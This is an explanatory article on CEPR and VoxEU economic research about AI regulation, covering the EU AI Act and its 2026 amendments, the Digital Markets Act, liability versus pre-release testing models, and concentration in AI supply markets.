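# CEPR and VoxEU on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and competition in AI markets

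## CEPR, VoxEU and the two European laws at issue

The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) is a network of economists in Europe and elsewhere. It issues working papers, runs the policy website VoxEU and co-publishes the journal *Economic Policy*. Since 2023, economists writing for CEPR and VoxEU have argued about how Europe should regulate artificial intelligence, who controls the chips, cloud services, data and models behind it, and what regulation costs. Much of the argument concerns two EU laws. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI according to the risks it poses. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), Regulation (EU) 2022/1925, restricts how the largest platform companies treat their rivals, business customers and users.

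### How CEPR works and what it publishes

The economist Richard Portes founded CEPR in 1983. *Centre for Economic Policy Research*, a profile on the site of the euro-area research network EABCN, calls it a "thinknet" whose economists are affiliates, not employees, and keep their posts at their home institutions. The DropTimes' *CEPR* puts their number at over 1,700.

CEPR takes no institutional policy positions, as its own profile, *Centre for Economic Policy Research*, states. An older European Commission profile contrasts it on this point with traditional think tanks, which employ researchers and take positions as institutions. The views on AI regulation in CEPR's papers and columns are therefore their authors' own, and two papers in the same series can recommend opposite things. CEPR does have funders with an interest in policy. An older copy of Wikipedia's *Centre for Economic Policy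 Research* lists central banks, private financial institutions and international organisations among them.

The three kinds of publication deserve different degrees of trust. A discussion paper is a full academic working paper, often 40 pages or more including proofs, data and appendices. Economists circulate it among themselves for comment before a journal has accepted it, so referees have usually not yet checked the results. According to Wikipedia, the series has 870 papers a year, though that figure is several years old.

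A VoxEU column is far shorter, usually one or two thousand words, and its readers include officials and journalists. CEPR set up the site in June 2007. Editors choose and edit the columns without academic peer review. Many columns summarise a longer paper and leave out most of the checks on its results, so readers who want to check a number need the full paper.

*Economic Policy* is a refereed journal. Its articles are about as long as discussion papers but are written for policymakers as well as specialists. Many authors present their drafts to a panel of economists, and the journal prints discussants' comments alongside the finished article. The same research may appear in more than one of these forms over several years, and its estimates can change between versions.

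### External harm and market power

Economists usually defend regulation by identifying a way that an unregulated market fails. In the work on AI, one such failure is external harm, which falls on people other than the developer and its customers. For example, if an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects bears the loss but has no contract with the developer.

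Suppose a developer and its customers together gain €10 million from a product, after their own costs, while other people lose €15 million. The developer will release it because it does not bear the €15 million loss, and society ends up €5 million worse off. If *b* is the benefit to the developer and its customers, *c* their cost and *h* the external harm, the product reaches the market whenever *b* is greater than *c*, but release is worthwhile for society only if *b* is greater than *c* + *h*. Governments can reduce this mismatch by requiring developers to meet conditions before release (prior approval) or to pay for harm afterwards (liability).

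Market power is a company's ability to keep its prices high, or its terms poor, without losing many customers to rivals. In AI it can arise from high fixed costs, which stay the same however many customers a company serves. Suppose training a model costs €1 billion and answering one query costs one cent. A company that answers 100 billion queries needs to recover one cent of training cost on each, so its average cost is two cents per query. A rival that answers 10 billion needs to recover ten cents on each, so its average cost is eleven cents. The larger company can undercut the smaller one without doing anything improper, and the market may have room for only a few developers.

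This makes market power hard to diagnose. A company that charged one cent per query would never earn back the €1 billion, so a price above running cost does not prove abuse. The worry is that the few surviving companies can charge more than they need to recover their investment, or shut out companies that depend on them for computing capacity.

Remedies for external harm can also increase market power. The costs of documentation, testing and legal advice are largely fixed, so they are higher per customer for a small company than for a large one. This is one reason the AI Act offers simplified procedures to smaller firms.

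### What the AI Act requires and who enforces it

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and bans those in the highest category. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Most everyday uses fall in the lowest category, where the Act imposes almost no duties.

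Most of the compliance work under the Act concerns high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, if the product itself needs an outside safety assessment. Companies that put high-risk systems on the market, called providers, must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness, and must complete a conformity assessment before sale.

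The term "prior approval" overstates what the AI Act requires for many high-risk systems. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an assessment by an outside body, and providers of other systems assess their own. A provider may also conclude that its system is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but it must document and register that conclusion.

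Transparency duties apply to some systems whether or not they are high-risk. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

The Act has separate rules for foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models, because they have no single intended use by which to classify them. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious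 incidents. Houthoff's *AI Act*, a law firm's summary, also lists a duty to protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The Commission reports that most providers of the most advanced models have signed it.

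National market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act for most AI systems, including most high-risk ones. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office, and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* puts the maximum for these fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allows fines of up to 7% or €35 million for banned practices.

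The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved more of this work to Brussels. The AI Office is now solely responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It therefore oversees a model developer's own chatbot, while a national authority generally oversees a recruitment tool that another company builds on the same model. National authorities also remain responsible for regulated products, critical infrastructure, and certain systems used by police, courts and banks. For the systems it oversees, the AI Office can inspect premises, order access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

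### The Digital Omnibus and the timetable in December 2026

That amending law began as a Commission proposal of 19 November 2025, part of a package of changes to EU digital rules known as the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) justified the proposal on the grounds that technical standards for high-risk systems did not exist and several governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) put more weight on politics, describing an attempt to cut red tape, boost competitiveness and head off criticism from large technology companies. The two explanations are compatible, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, supports the Commission's point about standards, recording that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August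 2025.

The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start six or twelve months after it decided that standards or other guidance were ready, with final dates in case it never made that decision. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, dropped that mechanism and wrote the final dates into the law. This gave companies certainty about when the rules would start, but ruled out an earlier start.

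| Rule | Original date | Proposed in November 2025 | Adopted in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after a Commission decision; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
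| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | Not proposed | 2 December 2026 |

Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have started.

Legislators adopted some of the Commission's other proposals only in part. The Commission had proposed ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and asking governments to encourage training instead. The final text keeps a duty on companies but requires no particular level of knowledge. The Commission also wanted to abolish registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, but the adopted law only shortens the form. Legislators extended several concessions for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business definition. They also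 moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028.

The proposal came with little analysis. The European Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million but prepared no impact assessment, on the ground that the changes were technical. The estimate counts administrative savings without subtracting any harm that might occur during the 16 months in which the Annex III rules would otherwise have applied. It also predates the changes that Parliament and the Council made.

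Much of the Act applies as of early December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the original eight bans took effect in February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, and the transparency rules in August 2026. The ban on sexual deepfakes and the marking duty for older systems started on 2 December 2026. Providers of general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk rules are a year or more away, and only one standard for them, on quality management, has been published, according to the European Parliament briefing.

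Even after the high-risk rules start, many existing products will be exempt. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant start date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The exemption spares companies the cost of reworking old products, but it also rewards them for launching early and leaving the design unchanged.

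Lawyers disagree about how much the Omnibus changed. The law firm DLA Piper stresses that the risk-based structure remains in place. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, sees that as the problem because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". That description is largely right about the high-risk requirements, since most of them take effect unchanged in 2027 and 2028, but it understates the new ban, the changed treatment of machinery and the AI Office's larger role.

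### The Digital Markets Act

The DMA addresses market power and applies to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper is a company with a significant impact on the EU market and an entrenched position, whose service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and also has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission designates a gatekeeper for specific core platform services. The law lists ten types, including search engines, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants and cloud computing. AI models are not a separate type, so economists dispute how far the law applies to them. For each designated service, the gatekeeper must follow a fixed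 list of duties and prohibitions, such as not ranking its own products above those of rivals. Unlike in an ordinary antitrust case, the Commission does not first have to prove harm to competition. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for a repeated infringement, and for systematic violations the Commission can order a company to sell part of its business.

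## Approval before release or liability after harm: the theory from 2023 to 2026

The AI Act relies mainly on duties before release rather than on liability for harm afterwards. Three CEPR discussion papers are relevant to that choice, and their conclusions depend on how much developers can pay, what they believe about the risks, and whether they face competitors.

### The case for liability

In November 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act's final text, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and two colleagues argued in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (discussion paper 18517) that the Act rested on the wrong principle. Two of the four are law professors and two study technology and business. Their argument is legal and economic, without a formal model or new data.

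Product safety law starts with a known harm and sets out the precautions that would prevent it. The paper questions whether this suits a general-purpose technology, because users and other companies will invent applications that no legislator has listed, as they did with earlier digital technologies. It also predicts that companies will design their products around detailed advance rules, so it favours penalising harmful outcomes instead.

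They object in particular to the draft Act's duties on data quality and human oversight. The draft required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", but nobody can tell whether data contain errors without a reliable picture of the truth to compare them with. Some errors also matter more than others. Random lens flare in photographs makes an image system less precise, whereas data that omit everyone who was offline at certain times can bias results. Human reviewers can check only a sample of a large system's outputs, so they will miss rare failures, and they often react too slowly to prevent harm. The final Act meets part of the objection on data quality, since it requires complete and error-free data only "to the best extent possible", but it keeps the oversight duty.

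The paper proposes replacing the high-risk rules with liability that depends on the source of a problem with the data. Exogenous problems arise independently of what developers and users do, for example when the world changes and old data become misleading. Endogenous problems come from people's strategic behaviour, such as feeding a system false data to manipulate its answers. Developers would be liable for exogenous problems. The deployer, the company that puts the system to use, would be liable for endogenous problems if the system is deployed once and rarely changes. If the system is continually updated, the developer and deployer would be jointly liable for them.

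The paper's example of a system deployed once is a camera that reads number plates at a car park. The developer must supply an update if a country redesigns its plates, but the car park's operator bears the loss if a driver gets in with a fake plate. For a chatbot that learns from its users, the developer and operator would be jointly liable, and both would have to correct unlawful outputs quickly. The developer could not pass that duty on by contract.

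The paper's scheme is flawed in treating a developer's failure to invest in good data, where competition is weak, as an endogenous problem, because the car park's operator would then be liable for its supplier's neglect. The paper also barely discusses developers that cannot afford to pay for the harm they cause, which is the next paper's starting point.

### Why one instrument may not be enough

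*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles 2023, discussion paper 18625) presents a formal model with one developer, *N* households and a regulator. The developer chooses how novel to make its product. Greater novelty makes the product more useful but its external harm harder to predict. Nobody knows the harm in advance, though everyone agrees on the probabilities. The developer can release the product to everyone at once or test it on a small group first, which reveals the harm exactly.

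The developer is a monopolist and charges users the product's full value, so it captures the whole benefit. But it is only one of the *N* + 1 people who would suffer the harm. If *v* is the product's total value and *d* is the expected harm to each person, immediate release is best for society only when *v* is at least (*N* + 1)*d*, but the developer releases without testing whenever *v* is at least *d*.

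Compulsory testing does not close this gap, because a developer that discovers moderate harm will still release the product if most of the harm falls on other people. If the regulator also makes release conditional on the test result, it can block harmful products, but the developer still has a reason to build something too novel because it ignores most of the harm that approved products do.

Unlimited liability solves the whole problem in this version of the model. A developer that pays for all the harm has the same interests as society, so it makes the right choices about novelty, testing and release. In practice liability is limited, because a court cannot collect more than a company has. The model therefore caps damages at the developer's revenue. Since the developer then expects to pay less than the harm it may cause, it tests too little and builds too novel a product. It still withdraws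 the product after a bad test, because damages would take all its revenue and it would also suffer its own share of the harm.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommended combining compulsory testing with liability, without requiring developers to get approval. This comes close to the best outcome if the test period is short compared with the product's life, although it needlessly delays products that are safe enough to release at once.

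### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and come from none of the papers. Releasing a product earns the developer 10, which is also the product's whole benefit to society. The product has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, in which case its release does 100 of harm to other people. A test costs 1 and reveals whether the product is dangerous. Releasing without a test is worth 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10 to society on average, while testing first and releasing only a safe product is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.

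| Choice | Value to society | Expected by a developer that can pay at most 5 | Expected by a fully liable developer that puts the danger at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release untested | −10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Test, and release only if safe | 7 | 7 | 8.95 |
| Test, and release regardless | −11 | 8 | 8.5 |

The developer in the third column has assets of 5, and courts cannot make it pay more. It prefers to skip the test. Compulsory testing alone does not help, because after a bad result the developer would still gain 10 − 5 = 5 by releasing. Society would be worse off than without the test, which would cost money and change nothing. The regulator must also be able to block the release. In the 2023 model it does not need that power, because the cap on what the developer can be made to pay equals revenue. If the cap here were 10, the developer would earn nothing by releasing a product it knew to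 be dangerous.

The developer in the last column can pay damages in full but thinks danger very unlikely, so it skips the test too. Testing is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 1 in 90, or about 1.1%. A regulator that knew how optimistic this developer was could correct for it by charging slightly more than double damages. A developer that put the probability at 0.1% would have to be charged roughly ten times the damages. The right penalty therefore depends on what the developer believes, which the regulator cannot observe.

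### The move to a two-stage rule

Disagreement of this kind is central to the March 2025 rewrite of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) assume that developers are at least as optimistic as society, that the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs, and that neither side changes its mind because the other disagrees. Under these assumptions, liability after harm fails even without a cap on damages, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little.

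The regulator could instead tax the expected harm before release. To work, the tax would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, so every developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. A single tax rate avoids that problem but leads more optimistic developers to run larger trials, regardless of what trial size is best.

In the paper's solution, the regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or to confine the product to a limited number of users in a regulatory sandbox. The limit balances the chance of learning from the trial against the harm the trial may do. After the trial, the regulator either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

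A limit on users succeeds where a tax fails because every developer in the model wants a larger trial than the regulator does. Each developer therefore expands to the limit regardless of its beliefs, so the regulator doesn't need to know what those beliefs are. The paper cites pilot schemes for self-driving cars and the sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up in 2015, which more than 50 financial regulators have since copied. These precedents show that regulators can run such schemes, but not that they choose the right limits.

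In the May 2026 version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) keep the two-stage rule and explain more fully when to use it. They find that liability works well if developers know much more than regulators, the two sides largely agree about the risks, and courts can make developers pay. Testing and approval become more attractive when disagreement is large, developers cannot pay, or harm is hard to trace to one product. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as evidence that companies do restrict releases to learn. This answers critics who thought such behaviour implausible, but it also shows that a developer may run a trial without being forced to.

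The two-stage rule succeeds in the later versions of the model partly because they leave out the developer's choice of what to build. In the 2023 version, almost the same rule failed because developers responded by building products that were too novel. The later versions start with a finished product, so they do not refute this objection, and a regulator that adopted the two-stage rule might still need liability to influence what developers build.

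### What changes when developers compete

All versions of that model have a single developer, whereas *AI Safety and Competition* by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026, discussion paper 21454) models two. Each has a product that may be unsafe and can release it now or wait one period. Immediate release reveals whether the product is safe, and the developer can withdraw it if it is not. A developer that waits can run a private test, which never flags a safe product but may miss an unsafe one. If one developer enters first with a safe product, it keeps more than half the market when the other arrives. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci attribute this advantage to user data, the use of AI in building better AI, and the cost of switching supplier.

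A single developer chooses the socially optimal timing if its liability equals the harm multiplied by its share of the total benefit. If consumers gain as much from a safe product as the developer does, the developer should pay for half the harm, because full liability would make it too cautious. This is consistent with the full liability in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, where the developer captures the entire benefit.

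Suitable liability can make the two developers' joint profit highest when they do what is best for society. Competition can still lead both to release early, because each gains by taking customers from the other, even though that gain adds nothing to their joint profit or to social welfare.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the model. Suppose each product is unsafe with probability 0.55, a safe product earns 1 per period, an unsafe one costs its developer 1 in damages, and tests are perfect. Early release then loses 0.10 on average, so the two developers' combined profit is highest if both wait. But suppose the first to enter would keep 80% of the market instead of half. If the products are always both safe or both unsafe, this advantage is worth 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135. That exceeds the loss, so each developer releases early whatever the other does.

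If the two risks are unrelated, both products are safe only about 20% of the time, and the advantage is worth about 0.06. Each developer then waits if it expects the other to wait. If it expects the other to release, it releases too, because the two would split the market and each would lose only 0.05. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race driven by "fear of missing out". Races are therefore more likely when developers build on similar technology.

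Rivalry can also cause too much delay. When private tests are poor and the products are similar, each developer would like the other to go first and reveal the danger. Which problem arises depends partly on the level of risk. In the paper's main case, as the probability of danger rises, developers first race, then delay too long, and finally reach a point where waiting is best for everyone.

The paper advises governments to set liability correctly, reduce the advantage of being first, and limit the similarity of AI systems. Governments have few means of doing the last two, so the paper concludes that direct rules such as the AI Act may be justified. It does not model the Act itself, so this supports intervention in general more than the EU's particular rules. Heavier damages could also slow a race. In the paper's example, raising them from 1 to 1.4 would make both developers wait. But when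 tests are imperfect, heavier damages would also discourage worthwhile later releases.

Outside CEPR, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most tasks. In the model, firms above a certain market size race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. One possible remedy in the paper is consolidation among developers, which would conflict with the usual aims of competition policy.

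### How closely EU law follows the theory

The AI Act resembles the two-stage rule proposed by Guerreiro and colleagues less closely than they suggest. They say that Europe's bans and sandboxes closely mirror their rule, citing Articles 57 and 60. Article 57 requires governments to provide sandboxes, but companies don't have to enter them. Article 60 lets companies test many high-risk systems in real conditions with the authorities' approval, normally for up to six months, extendable by another six. It sets no general cap on the number of users. Most providers of high-risk systems can then assess their own products and start selling them. Authorities can order a dangerous system off the market, but companies generally don't need permission to expand.

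The Act's exemption for high-risk systems already on sale may even add to the advantage of being first that worries Choi and colleagues.

Liability rules have made less progress. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to bring claims under national laws that require proof of fault. As Kretschmer and colleagues describe it, people could have demanded evidence from the provider of a high-risk system suspected of causing damage, and courts would have presumed a link between the provider's fault and the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so that October.

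A revised Product Liability Directive survived and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving that the manufacturer was at fault, but they must still show that the product was defective. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a job applicant rejected by a biased AI system must rely on other laws.

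The Act requires developers of foundation models to publish a summary of their training content, which is similar to the disclosure of inputs that Kretschmer and colleagues wanted. Under their proposal, however, developers could escape liability only by disclosing enough about their inputs, and the Act does not link disclosure to liability in this way.

### Observable harm, competent regulators and reversible release

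All these proposals depend on someone noticing the harm. Rejected applicants may never learn that software misjudged them, and no court can easily trace political polarisation to one model. Guerreiro and colleagues take this as a reason to act before release, but a regulator that cannot measure harm will also struggle to interpret a trial. Some harms appear only when millions of people use a product. In the later versions of their model, harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which makes a small trial more informative than it may be in reality.

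The right decision can depend on what share of dangerous products a test catches. In the worked example, if the test catches half of them, testing followed by release has a value of −2 to society, so it would be better to keep the product off the market. The test is worth running only if it catches at least about 61% of dangerous products.

The case for the two-stage rule also depends on a competent regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so their proof that approval beats taxation assumes the regulator is right about the risk. If the optimistic developer in the example is right, a compulsory test wastes only 0.55, whereas if the regulator is right and the test is skipped, society loses 17. This supports requiring cheap, reliable tests even when the regulator may be too pessimistic. It is a weaker argument for letting the regulator block products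 on its own judgement, particularly since large companies may influence the regulator, a danger Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge.

The assumption that a release can be reversed may be the hardest to defend. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. The duty that Kretschmer and colleagues propose, to correct unlawful outputs, is also of little use if the harm is already permanent. Guerreiro and colleagues would allow an irreversible release only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, with no trial stage. This overlooks that a developer can first offer the model through its own servers, where it can still withdraw it, and publish it for download only after a trial.

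## Who controls chips, cloud, data and models: 2024 to 2026

Choi and colleagues found that competition can push AI developers to release products too early. But having too few developers is also a problem. The main *Economic Policy* article on this problem is by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Jai Vipra, a technology policy researcher at Cornell University. They presented it to the journal's panel in April 2024, and the journal published it in 2025.

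### Training costs and the number of developers

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra 2024), the revised version of the article, divides the cost of a foundation model into three parts. Pre-training, which produces the general model, is a large one-time cost for the developer. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, adds a smaller fixed cost each time. Running the model costs little per query.

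The large fixed cost gives bigger developers the cost advantage described earlier, known as economies of scale. For example, if training a model costs €1 billion and 100 million people want to use it, a single developer must recover €10 from each user, but two developers that split the users equally must each recover €20. There are also economies of scope, because the developer pays for pre-training only once and the same model can edit letters, plan trips and check code.

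The number of developers the market can support depends on how much users will pay above running costs. If each user in the example pays €25 above running costs, the total is €2.5 billion, enough to support two developers. If the next model costs €3 billion to train, the market can support only one developer if this amount doubles to €5 billion, but still two if it triples. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether training costs or expected profits will rise faster.

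Korinek and Vipra report that spending on compute for leading models grew about 3.1 times a year over 15 years, and that if this continued, models could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. That projection is very sensitive to its starting point. Their draft for the April panel, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), put the cost of Google's Gemini at about $630 million, roughly three-quarters of it for compute. The revised version uses a later estimate of $130 million for compute. At the same growth rate, the older compute figure reaches about $1.3 trillion in 2030 and the newer one about $350 billion, and few companies could afford either.

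### Tipping, and a forecast that softened

A market tips when one company gets so far ahead that its rivals cannot catch up. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where companies entered rapidly and lost heavily for years before one or a few survivors earned monopoly profits. They attribute that outcome to economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from user data, and users' reluctance to switch.

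Not all of these forces are as strong in AI. Network effects are weaker, since someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when other people join. User data help improve models but are not the main source of improvement. Korinek and Vipra also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging companies can catch up if each extra batch of data adds much less than the last.

Unlike platforms, AI developers can also use a better model to write code and do research, and so build the next model faster. If progress does not become harder too quickly, the leader's advantage grows with each generation of models. Outsiders will struggle to measure this effect, because it depends on models that developers use internally.

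Korinek and Vipra became more cautious as the market changed. In their first draft, from September 2023, they expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company could serve it more cheaply than several. By April 2024 they wrote of a "tendency towards concentration", and in the final abstract they say only that economies of scale and scope "may create" such a tendency in future. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's promotional summary for general readers, was less cautious and warned that the market "may become extremely concentrated".

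In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models, and the OpenAI and Microsoft products that used it together had 69% of the generative AI market. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the price of its output by 92% in under 20 months. Korinek and Vipra compare the leading models using a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers. If one model scores Δ points more than another, users prefer its answer with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, so users would prefer its answer only about 55% of the time.

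Elon Musk's xAI reached third place in that ranking within 17 months of its founding, which shows that newcomers could still enter, though only with enormous funds. The theory hardly changed between drafts, and the conclusion of the final version still describes a "strong tendency toward concentration", although the forecast in the abstract is milder.

### Vertical integration and the proposed remedies

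A company that develops a foundation model can integrate vertically into both the inputs the model needs and the products that use it. Google designs its own AI chips, trains Gemini on them and builds Gemini into Gmail and its office software. A company in that position may deny rivals an input or a route to customers, or offer them worse terms. But integration can also lower prices. If a cloud company and a model developer each add 20% to their costs, the customer pays 44% more than the underlying cost, whereas a combined company adds only one margin.

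Companies can get much of this control without a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Korinek and Vipra call such deals "acquisitions-by-proxy" and want competition authorities to examine them, along with exclusive contracts and large investments. They also favour stronger powers to block purchases of young rivals in advance, because a buyer may already have learned a start-up's secrets by the time a court reverses the deal.

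To prevent tipping, they suggest public datasets and, in some cases, compulsory data sharing, which they admit conflicts with privacy law. Authorities could also order companies to keep some data separate, so that a cloud provider could not use it to train its own models. Business customers could switch more easily with common technical standards or with services that offer several models for one fee. To limit the advantage that better models give in research, governments could require developers to share their findings and give outsiders prompt access to their best tools.

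If foundation models become as essential as electricity, Korinek and Vipra would borrow from public utility regulation and require developers to offer similar customers the same terms. They would also hold AI services to the same liability and licensing rules as the people they compete with, so that a company gains no advantage from replacing a regulated professional with software.

Most of these measures do not lower the cost of training, which is central to Korinek and Vipra's account of why the market may concentrate. Easier switching can make a leader's position less secure, but it does not give a rival the money to buy chips. Publicly funded research and open-source models reduce the cost of entry. However, Korinek and Vipra warn that publishing research or releasing models openly may become too dangerous as AI grows more capable, and that governments may then have to give up some competition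 for safety.

### The five layers of supply

Leonardo Gambacorta and Vatsala Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), extend the analysis beyond models. *Big techs' AI empire*, their 2025 VoxEU column, divides the supply of AI into five layers and finds large technology companies active in all of them. The column summarises a longer BIS paper. They also summarise that paper in *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (2025), which describes each layer's market in more detail.

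| Layer | Market structure | Main forces |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia had over 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023 | Early entry; software that ties customers to its chips |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 74% in 2023 | High fixed costs; network effects; fees for moving data out; bundling |
| Training data | Less concentrated, but shifting towards large companies | Shrinking supply of new public data; private data from existing services |
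| Foundation models | Over 300 models, with a handful of leading developers | Training costs; economies of scale and scope; user inertia |
| Applications | Many products, but ChatGPT had 60% of the chatbot market in 2024 | Early entry; possible network effects |

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing its products, is above 70%. This is the closest the two economists come to evidence of high prices, but gross margin excludes research costs. They cite a more specific problem in cloud computing, where the largest providers charge customers more to move their data out than the transfer costs, and more than smaller competitors charge. From 12 January 2027, another EU law, the Data Act, bans charges for switching providers, which should remove part of this problem.

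Publishers are restricting access to training data. Korinek and Vipra cite a count in which 79% of major US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Google, Meta and Microsoft can train models on material from their own services, which newcomers cannot get. Developers can also generate artificial training data, but this takes more compute. A shortage of data could therefore make them more dependent on the chip and cloud companies.

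In 2023, large technology companies provided 33% of the capital raised by AI companies and 67% of the capital raised by generative AI companies. These figures measure influence only roughly, since a minority investor may have little control and a few very large deals can dominate a single year's total. Gambacorta and Shreeti add that investments often come with exclusive cloud contracts, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. But Microsoft had loosened that exclusivity in January 2025, and in November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon.

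The column's central argument is that large technology companies benefit from a "cloud-model-data loop". Control of cloud computing helps them build better models, which attract users, whose data help improve the next models. Gambacorta and Shreeti acknowledge that the loop's strength depends on how good the companies' data are and how much each extra batch improves a model, but they do not estimate either.

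Concentration creates several risks, according to the column. Dominant companies could raise prices, hold down wages, and steer research towards what is profitable rather than what is socially useful. A fault or cyberattack at one supplier could disrupt many industries at once. If banks rely on the same models and data, they may also buy and sell together in a crisis and make it worse. The column contains no measurements of these harms. The risk from a single supplier's failure is the easiest to accept, because it requires only that many companies depend on that supplier, whether or not it abuses its position.

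### The forecast against the evidence of 2026

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026, tracks which language models offer the best performance available at each price. Over three years, the number of developers with such a model rose from two to eight, and a model usually stayed in that group for only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of companies developing language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 to 47, and prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%.

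This is strong evidence against the near-monopoly that Korinek and Vipra expected in 2023. It is weaker evidence against tipping, because their comparison with digital platforms implies years of fierce competition before the weaker companies fail. The growing number of developers suggests that this shake-out had not begun by April 2026. But the OECD found little data on market shares, and a developer can briefly have the best model without taking many customers from a better-known rival.

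Lower prices also do not guarantee lower bills. The OECD measures prices per token, a fragment of text, and AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots. If the price per token falls by 80% but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

The OECD brief describes concentration in chips and cloud computing as persistent, but its market shares are the 2023 figures from Gambacorta and Shreeti, so they cannot show whether concentration has changed since. The brief's newer evidence is about investment. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Few rivals can match that, although so much new capacity could also make compute cheaper.

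The OECD raises a newer concern that limited releases of the best models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, can give large incumbents an unfair advantage. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the Mythos release as a way to learn about risks. Both may be right, in which case a regulator that requires limited trials should also care about who gets to take part.

### How the Digital Markets Act reaches AI

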